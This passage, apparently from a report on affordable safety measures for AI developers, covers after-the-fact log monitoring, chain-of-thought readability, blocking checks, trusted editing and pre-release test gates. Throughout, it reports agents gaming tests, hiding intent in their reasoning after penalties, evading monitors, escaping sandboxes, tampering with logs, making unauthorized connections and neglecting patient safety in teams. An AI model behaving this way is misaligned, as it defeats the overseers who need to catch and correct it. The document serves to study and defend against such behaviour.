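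A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit requires people to be available at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes more than four employees working 40 hours each, before holidays or illness. OpenAI pages three teams. Ten people could take turns carrying a pager, but if most alarms were false, they would soon tire of it and would probably clear alerts too quickly.

### Anthropic's measures of oversight

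CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* summarizes figures that Anthropic published on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Among new users, about 20 percent of sessions run with full automatic approval, in which Claude acts without asking permission for each step. The share rises to over 40 percent as users gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, which suggests that they stop approving each action and intervene when something looks wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

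Anthropic measures how closely people, mostly customers, watch an agent while they work with it, while OpenAI reports the compute overhead of an automated monitor and the time limit for a response. Neither set of figures measures what share of real sabotage the company would catch, so they aren't enough to judge which company oversees its agents better.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on its employees to monitor agents. Approving every step is tedious, and people do it less as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Claude's questions are a welcome form of oversight that needs no separate monitor, but they depend on the agent wanting to be corrected. A scheming agent would ask about the unclear parts of its assignment without mentioning its sabotage.

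Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. An automated monitor could help reviewers by flagging the changes that deserve a closer look.

### Why ten people could run it

After-the-fact monitoring of internal use is the measure that even the skeptical commenters under *Ten people on the inside* considered feasible for a small team at a careless company. The team needs only a copy of the agents' logs and some compute, and it can read the logs overnight without delaying anyone's work. If the monitor crashes, the agents keep working and the team catches up the next day. A blocking check that crashed could stop the whole company's work, so the engineers responsible for that work would insist on controlling the check.

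The team can also build the system gradually. It might start with one model that reads a few hundred sessions a night, as a small version of OpenAI's March monitor, and add stages as it learns which alerts are useful. Activation probes would probably have to wait, since another team would need to install them in the software that runs the model. Replacing the probes in the 1.8 percent cascade above with a small text model that adds 2 percent to the agents' compute would raise the overhead to 3.8 percent. Covering all the internal agents would then take 0.76 percent of the company's compute, which fits within a budget of 1 percent but not 0.3 percent.

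Some of that compute might be free. Nobody is waiting for the results, so the monitor can run whenever chips are idle. At the hypothetical company that Larsen and Dean describe, idle chips account for most of the final 9 percent of compute.

By the time the ten read the log the next morning, an agent may already have done harm. The delay matters a great deal if the agent steals data or escapes from the company's servers, but less for the two dangers that the AI Futures Project ranks highest, which are hidden flaws in training code and sabotaged safety experiments. A hidden flaw does little damage until the company trains a model with it, which may be weeks later, and people can rerun a sabotaged experiment if they find out in time. The review could catch both, provided that the logs are complete and the agent's written reasoning or actions reveal what it did.

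Monitoring would also give the ten evidence of how the company's own models behave in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring in training and internal use as one of three ways to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior. A record of the company's own agent disabling a safety check may persuade a doubtful manager more than an experiment from another lab.

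The ten have no authority to stop anything. Unlike OpenAI's staff, who can pause a training run, they can only send a message and hope that someone acts on it. They would be wise to find a manager with that authority before the first serious alert and agree on which findings would justify a pause.

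## Keeping the model's written reasoning readable

A monitor that reads agents' logs catches more if the logs include the agents' chain of thought and if that reasoning describes what the agents were actually doing. Collecting this evidence adds little to the budget because the model already writes the reasoning as part of its work. To keep the reasoning accurate, a developer mostly has to avoid training methods that would teach the model to write reasoning that doesn't match what it does.

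### Why a model writes down its plans

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each token because it has a limited number of layers. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, an agent that tries to pass a test without fixing the bug may have to find the test file, work out which line to change and check that the cheat worked. Unless all of that is easy for the model, some of the plan will appear in its written reasoning.

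The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning makes a system much easier to monitor. In 2025, OpenAI had a monitor read an agent's reasoning and actions during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The agent discovered two cheats that worked in nearly all the training environments, and the monitor was very good at spotting attempts to subvert the tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested many models, found that monitors reading the chain of thought did better than those reading only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

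The reasoning also helps after an incident. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. His remarks appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 analysis of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### How a penalty teaches a model to hide

Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly 30 percent of the time, but can always pass by editing the test. The grader gives one point for passing. A developer notices the cheating in the chain of thought and deducts a point whenever the reasoning mentions it. Training then favors cheating without mentioning it, because that earns 1 point, while an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average and a cheat mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.

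OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model's bad thoughts may improve performance in the short run but does not eliminate misbehavior, and can cause the model to hide its intent. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the company recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on a frontier model's reasoning.

In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most 89 percent of them before the penalty and 64 percent afterwards. Counting only the openly discussed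 shortcuts would have overstated how much the penalty helped. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Some rewards on reasoning are harmless. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes experiments with two tasks: inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the result, and could largely predict which pairs would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. In the coin task, a reward for writing out each flip would help the model reach the right answer, while a penalty for mentioning coins would conflict with that goal. A developer in a hurry is probably still better off banning all rewards on reasoning, because classifying each one correctly takes more care.

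### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies with such a ban have broken it without noticing. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and a series of Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. A new automated system found the mistake by scanning past runs. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

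OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI had three reasons for thinking the damage was small:

- Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that did not.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
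- In separate experiments, deliberate pressure on the reasoning failed to change various features of it, and all but one of these experiments involved more affected attempts than any released model had.

Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the accident had raised. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those attempts. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall. Penalizing so few would not change the average score, but in a huge training run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer gave a 3 percent chance that the accident had suppressed such concerning statements. A monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, but the company would have lost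 an early warning that its model was misaligned.

Anthropic made similar mistakes more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. If two of the best-resourced developers failed to follow a rule they believed in, a careless company will probably break it too unless someone checks.

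### OpenAI's two warning signs

Reasoning may not stay readable even with perfect restraint. OpenAI tracks two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor. The first is how much the model can do without writing any reasoning. The second, controllability, is how well it can follow instructions about the content of its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word.

The early results on controllability were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing. Controllability fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it dropped more than tenfold during training.

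Six months later, GPT-6 Astra obeyed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Controllability now rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It could underperform on a test without being caught when told to, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

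A model could still benefit from written reasoning without revealing its intentions. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares such a model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook, so he can note the train times but not the plot.

The decline also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, and its other tests support that view. But a model that writes less about its misbehavior would also receive fewer flags. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes greater safety and weaker monitoring as the two sides of a seesaw. The flags alone can't show how much of the drop comes from better behavior and how much from weaker monitoring.

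In November, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that a model can do more without written reasoning if its pretrained network has lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the network is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design, or architecture, also let the model do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

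A developer can't simply avoid all four causes. Lower perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, and reinforcement learning produces much of what customers pay for. The developer has more choice about architecture and model-written data. Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but take them together as evidence that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

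### What AISI found in December

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from AISI's pre-release model tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

Without writing out any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The true increase may be smaller, since AISI had warned in September that test problems in the training data might have inflated its estimate for Astra. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of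 thousands of words.

Another test placed agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

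The sandbox result weakens the case for replacing written reasoning with a record of actions. In OpenAI's tests, however, monitors that read only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. The tests covered different models and tasks, so both results may be right. Combining written reasoning with action records still seems best. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs, but their reasoning stayed transparent when they did. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

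### What restraint costs

Checking that no grader sees the reasoning takes the fewest resources. A team could put a unique phrase into the chain of thought in a test run and search the graders' inputs for it, which uses negligible compute. If two engineers took three weeks to build an automatic check and one of them then spent a day a month maintaining it, the work would take about 42 working days in the first year, or 2 percent of a ten-person team's time.

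The developer also has to give up some training rewards. A developer may be tempted to penalize reasoning that openly discusses cheating, because the penalty takes minutes to add and the numbers improve at once. Without it, someone has to find and repair the faulty task or grader, which takes longer but removes the reason to cheat. A developer may also want to train for shorter reasoning to save compute. If reasoning accounts for half of the compute used to run an agent, keeping it a fifth longer than necessary adds 10 percent to the running cost.

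The ban also doesn't cover every way training affects the reasoning. Redwood's reviewer points out that rewarding a model's answers can affect its chain of thought, and that a new model may learn bad habits from text an older one wrote. Both effects may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Giving up all model-written training data would avoid the second, but few developers in a race would consider it.

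### When a better design makes it expensive

Keeping reasoning readable could become much more expensive if developers find a more efficient architecture that reasons without words. Astra already uses a mild version called recurrent depth, in which the network processes the same text several times before producing a token. A network that uses its 100 layers twice can do 200 steps of calculation between tokens, none of which appear in its written reasoning.

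Early reports raised fears that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning. Pachocki replied that the longest chain of calculation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions that explanation because the drop was larger than the earlier trend would suggest. Greenblatt is more concerned that developers will keep extending the technique until models reason almost entirely without words.

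The cost of refusing such a design is roughly

share of compute lost = share of compute affected × saving refused

Suppose 80 percent of a company's compute goes to training and running models that could use the new design. If the design saves 2 percent of the compute needed for the same results, a company that refuses it gives up 1.6 percent of its total compute. If the design saves 5 percent, the company gives up 4 percent, which is more than the whole budget Shlegeris imagines for a careless company. If the design halves the compute needed, the company gives up 40 percent. No small safety budget could cover that, and a rival that accepted the design would move ahead.

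A developer could refuse a much better design without falling behind only if its competitors did the same. There is some industry support for such restraint. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to consider how their design choices affect the readability of reasoning. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended that companies publish standard tests of that readability. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of readability beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not name the limit.

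People outside the companies cannot yet check such a promise well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four figures that developers could feasibly publish: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehavior a monitor detects, and how much the reasoning adds to detection. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four.

### Whether to buy something that may not last

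In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that, if greater capability alone explains the decline, this kind of monitoring will fail within a year, and possibly within six months, unless developers find a way to improve it. A developer that relies entirely on readable reasoning could soon be left without a defense.

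That is a good reason to invest in other methods as well, but not to start grading the reasoning now. The check on graders takes 42 working days and would be worth having even if it protected the evidence for only one more year. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of the company's strategy with "no good substitute now."

The case for keeping a model's reasoning readable is weaker when it requires large sacrifices. A company acting alone would give up a lot of compute by refusing a better architecture, and the reasoning might become unreadable anyway as models become more intelligent. Present evidence doesn't show that refusing would be a good use of a small safety budget.

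 Joint limits on architecture would be worth much more, because they would remove the competitive penalty.

The ten worried employees can't veto an architecture, but they could offer to build and run the check on graders if the training team gives them access to the graders' inputs. They would still need that team to fix any problem they found. Google's figures should help them explain why a penalty that seems to be working may be making things worse.

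The team could also track how quickly the chain of thought is becoming less useful as evidence. The team can detect some shortcuts without reading the reasoning, for example by looking for edited test files. For each new model, it could collect 300 confirmed shortcuts and count how many the model mentioned in its chain of thought. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a change like the one at Google. If the share of shortcuts mentioned fell steeply, the team could move its remaining compute toward activation probes and closer checks of what agents do.

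## Checking or correcting work before it takes effect

A monitor that reads agents' logs overnight may detect that an agent deleted a database eight hours earlier. A check that must approve each action before it runs could prevent the deletion. This check uses about the same compute because it reads the same text, but the developer can't delay it until chips are idle. A developer could also ask a person to approve each action, or have another model rewrite the work before it takes effect.

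| Method | Waiting time | Compute | Staff time | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check by a model | Seconds per action held | Reading what it holds | Settling disputed blocks | Suffers when it blocks harmless actions |
| After-the-fact check by a model | None | Reading what it covers | Reading alerts | Unchanged, but harm may already be done |
| Human approval | Minutes or hours | Almost none | The most of the four | Depends on the reviewer's attention |
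| Trusted editing | As long as the rewriting takes | Reading and writing | Little | May lose some of the stronger model's skill |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines blocking safeguards with alignment training, isolation and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes the document and describes a September incident that shows how slow an after-the-fact response can be. An agent in training had connected to an outside service without authorization. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, but this shortens only the last step of such a response.

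OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while it found the cause and added blocks. A developer that avoids blocking checks may still lose time in a single stretch later. One such pause a year would take up 3 percent of the year.

### Calculating the delay

The average delay per action is

average delay = share of actions held × time per check

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, and six of them (3 percent) would be hard to undo. A model can check an action in two seconds, while a person takes nine minutes to notice the request and one more to read it.

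| Actions held | Who checks | Average delay per action | Delay per task | Staff time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | A model | 2 seconds | 6.7 minutes | None |
| All | A person | 10 minutes | 33 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Hard to undo | A model | 0.06 seconds | 12 seconds | None |
| Hard to undo | A person | 18 seconds | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Hard to undo | A model, which refers 5% to a person | 0.96 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 18 seconds |

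Holding only the actions that are hard to undo removes 97 percent of the delay, whoever does the checking. The other actions can be checked afterward, because the developer can still repair the damage. Having a model check first removes most of the remaining delay from human review. The average delay is 3.2 minutes, but about three quarters of tasks never wait for a person, and most of the rest wait ten minutes.

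At a million actions a day, or 5,000 such tasks, the last arrangement takes 25 hours of staff time a day, about three full-time jobs. That is too much for a team of ten, particularly since someone has to be available at night. Covering only the most sensitive 5 percent of tasks would take a little over an hour a day.

Only some of this delay slows the company down, because while one agent waits, its chips can work on another task. The delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, or when a person is waiting for the agent.

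A developer can also reduce the number of actions that are hard to undo. If a delete command moves files into a holding folder for a week, a reviewer can check the deletions the next morning and still reverse them. Agents can also edit a separate copy of the code, so no action has to wait for a check until they ask to merge their edits into the version everyone uses. Both measures take some engineering time to set up, then save waiting time on every task.

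### What human approval catches

People are poor at reviewing a long series of small actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests from the company's coding agent. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But in a direct test, according to Hyrax, testers stopped a dangerous command in only 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 percent), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

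People review work better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. This suggests that they read plans properly, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan simply for being bad. A developer with little staff time should ask people to approve the plan and perhaps the finished result, and leave the approval of individual steps to a model.

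### Automatic approval

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built models that approve actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross its boundary. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In the example above, that would cut the wait for people from an hour to 18 seconds. The reviewing agent approves about 99 percent of the actions it reviews, and when it refuses one, Codex often finds a safer way to continue.

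OpenAI holds an action for review only if it would cross the sandbox's boundary. The actions its documentation lists are requests for wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the allowed folders and visits to new websites. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide says the reviewer should block destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage, as well as attempts to send secrets to untrusted destinations or weaken security broadly. This is close to stopping only what is hard to undo, since nobody can recall a secret once it has left the company. OpenAI requires its own employees to use the system by default when they work with Codex.

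The sandbox takes staff time to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A boundary that is too tight sends more actions to the reviewer, and one that is too loose lets dangerous actions run unchecked.

Anthropic's approval system has two stages. According to gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly held 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions, while the full system wrongly held 0.4 percent. In a task of 200 actions, that would reduce needless interruptions from 17 to about one. But the full system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than it should, compared with 6.6 percent for the first stage.

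An outside stress test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81 percent), and wrongly held 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The test used scenarios that varied the scope and risk of the actions, so they were probably harder than ordinary work. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous by itself, but an agent that changes ten records when the user meant one may have issued a normal command. A developer should expect a catch rate near 89 percent only for obvious cases.

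It can be easy to persuade a careless company to adopt automatic approval, because it may save time. Anthropic found that business users who adopted it submitted about 25 percent more code changes, though these users may have been more productive anyway, so the true gain could be smaller. Automatic approval reduces delay where a model replaces employees who approve actions by hand. It adds delay where agents already run without any approval, so the safety team will have to argue for it there.

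### Checking the whole task

A series of actions can do harm even if each one looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's tests had not anticipated, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring access, the company added a monitor that follows the entire task and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

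This arrangement causes little delay because the agent works at full speed until something looks wrong. However, actions before the pause have already taken effect, so a developer still needs to hold the ones it could not undo before they run. The monitor's record also grows with every step. If the monitor reread a 200-step task from the beginning after each step, it would process about 100 times as much text as reading it once. It could instead reread the record only after every tenth step, or reuse its earlier calculations.

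When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Starting cautiously makes sense for a new and poorly understood model, but a team with little political capital might have to start with a monitor that rarely interrupts and make it more cautious later, since a monitor that interrupts everyone in its first week may be turned off.

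Real alerts seem to be rare enough for this to work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's earlier after-the-fact monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest severity level. If those sessions are typical, a person who had to approve every session would spend almost all their time approving harmless work.

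### Monitoring attached to text generation

A blocking check would cause almost no delay if its result were ready as soon as the model finished writing. One proposal, from an online discussion of safety plans for a short lead, would do this with a model the developer may already be running.

Developers often speed up a large model with speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the tokens it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects, and the small model continues from there. The small model therefore processes all the text the large model produces.

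The proposal would give the small model extra outputs, called heads, that estimate, for example, whether the current text is part of a deceptive plan. Each head works much like an activation probe, so running it takes almost no compute once the developer has trained it.

The proposal includes no test results. A small model may fail to detect subtle sabotage, so its warnings would be most useful for deciding which actions a better monitor should hold. The developer would also have to retrain the heads whenever it replaced the small model. A developer that doesn't use speculative decoding would also have to pay to run the small model.

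### Trusted editing

In trusted editing, a weaker but more trusted model corrects a stronger model's work before anyone uses it. Redwood Research's early experiments on short programming problems suggest that this can prevent much deliberate harm while keeping most of the stronger model's usefulness. The editor is slower and more expensive than a monitor because it has to write as well as read.

Suppose a stronger model writes 2,000 tokens of code, and writing a token takes five times as much compute as reading one. A weaker model, which uses a fifth as much compute per token, then checks or corrects the code. If it reads the code and writes a 50-token verdict, it adds 4.5 percent to the compute used to write the code. If it reads the code and rewrites all of it, it adds 24 percent. At 100 tokens a second, the verdict takes half a second to write and the full rewrite takes 20 seconds. If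 the weaker model writes out only its changes, and they affect a tenth of the code, the added compute falls to 6 percent and the writing time to two seconds.

The loss of quality may matter more than the compute. It can be written as

quality after editing = W + k × (S − W)

W is the weaker model's success rate, S the stronger model's, and k the share of the stronger model's advantage that survives editing. If the weaker model succeeds on 50 percent of tasks, the stronger one on 80 percent, and k is 0.8, the edited work succeeds 74 percent of the time. Editing lowers the success rate by six percentage points, which still leaves it 24 points above the weaker model's.

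Now suppose the company upgrades the stronger model until it succeeds on 95 percent of tasks. Its code is harder for the old editor to follow, so the editor more often mistakes clever code for an error and removes it. If k drops to 0.4, the edited work succeeds only 68 percent of the time, which is worse than before the upgrade. Few developers in a race would accept a 27-point loss, so trusted editing suits a period when the most capable trusted model is not far behind the strongest model.

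A developer can reduce both the overhead and the loss of quality by editing only suspicious work. If the monitor in this example reads everything and sends 5 percent to the editor for a full rewrite, the total overhead is 5.7 percent, and in the original case the average loss of quality is 0.3 points. This also gives the developer an alternative to rejecting suspicious work or asking a person about it.

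### Review in teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and having the agents check one another seems natural. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

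With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and between 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points.

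Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to fix it once they knew. In the sepsis task, these behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. Each agent kept to its own part, and none took responsibility for the whole. Requiring a reviewer to approve each part did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably help either.

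The best results came from naming one of the eight coders safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Across the five models, the lead alone increased the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, the specification alone increased it by 15, and the two together increased it by 32. The effect of the lead alone varied from model to model, and the combination was the most reliable in both programming tasks.

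These changes need only a few lines of instructions and a short document, with no extra agent and almost no staff time. The safety lead uses some compute on tests the team would otherwise have skipped. The changes also reduce usefulness, because a program that catches more sepsis treats more patients and saves less money. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models that were trying to cooperate. A scheming safety lead would offer no protection, so this measure prevents neglect but does not replace a monitor.

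### When to buy delay

Whether to hold an action until it has been checked depends on how much harm this prevents that a later check could not undo. Suppose one in 100,000 hard-to-undo actions is harmful, and a check stops 80 percent of the harmful ones. If a model takes two seconds to check each action, the agents wait about 69 hours for every harmful action stopped. A leaked secret or a lost dataset could easily do the company more harm than that delay, and an 11-day pause certainly would. If a person takes ten minutes to check each action, the agents wait almost 21,000 hours, which few incidents would justify. The person would also have to catch 80 percent of the harmful actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did.

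The start of a long process is a particularly good time to pause for review. A hidden flaw in training code does most of its damage once training begins, so a developer could let agents edit freely and hold the finished code for a two-hour review before the run starts. The review would add 0.15 percent to an eight-week run. People could not read all of the code in two hours, but a model could read the changes and people could look at whatever it flagged. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can review thoroughly, and recommend automated review as one of several checks.

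The ten worried employees can't impose any of this. Their best opportunity is probably where the company already makes agents wait for human approval, since they could offer to shorten that wait. They could also write the instructions for a safety lead and give them to any colleague who runs a team of agents. For everything else, they would do better to keep reading the logs afterwards until an incident makes the company willing to accept a delay.

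## Tests a model must pass before training continues or release

Unlike a blocking check, which holds up a single action, an eval gate holds up the whole model until it passes predetermined tests. The developer runs these tests at a fixed point, such as before a large training run, before employees start using the model, or before release.

Some of these tests check whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-protected computer. If it does, the developer needs stronger safeguards. Other tests measure how the model behaves when it has a chance to cheat, lie or get around a restriction. Bad behavior suggests that something went wrong in training, and the developer may have to find the cause and train again.

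The developer usually writes the tests, marks them and decides what a failure means, though it may also invite outsiders such as AISI to test the model. If nobody has agreed in advance what happens after a failure, managers who want to release the model will look for reasons to dismiss the result.

### When a gate is worth having

Running tests usually costs much less than acting on the results. Experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) say that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which went far beyond an ordinary test, probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. Anthropic spends $15 million on compute in about three hours, and postponing a release by two weeks costs far more than the investigation did.

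A gate is worth having if

p × d × H > T + (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the chance that the model is unsafe, d is the chance that the tests detect an unsafe model, and H is the harm avoided by acting on the result, minus the cost of fixing the model. T is the cost of testing, f is the share of safe models that fail the tests, and D is the cost of the delay from a false alarm.

Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model would do $20 billion of avoidable damage. The tests cost $5 million and catch 60 percent of unsafe models. They also fail 5 percent of safe models, and each false alarm causes a two-week delay that the company counts as a $500 million loss. The tests prevent 0.02 × 0.6 × $20 billion = $240 million of expected damage. Their expected cost is $5 million + 0.98 × 0.05 × $500 million = $29.5 million. The other rows of the table change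 one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Expected damage prevented | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $240 million | $29.5 million |
| The chance that the model is unsafe is 0.1 percent | $12 million | $30 million |
| The tests catch only 6 percent of unsafe models | $24 million | $29.5 million |
| Half of all safe models fail | $240 million | $250 million |

In the starting example, false alarms make up five sixths of the cost, so halving their rate saves about five times as much as halving the price of the tests. The second row shows why an unconcerned developer may refuse a gate that a worried one considers well worth the cost. The unconcerned developer's leaders may also not count harm to people outside the company, which would make the gate look even less worthwhile.

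Four out of five failures in the starting example would be false alarms. After a few of them, a manager may start to ignore failures. The company could examine each failure more closely before it delays anything. Suppose this second check costs $10 million, including the cost of a few hours of delay, and that it dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the real ones. The worried developer's net benefit would barely change, falling from about $210 million to $208 million. The developer in the second row would go from an expected loss of $18 million to a gain of about $3 million.

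### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

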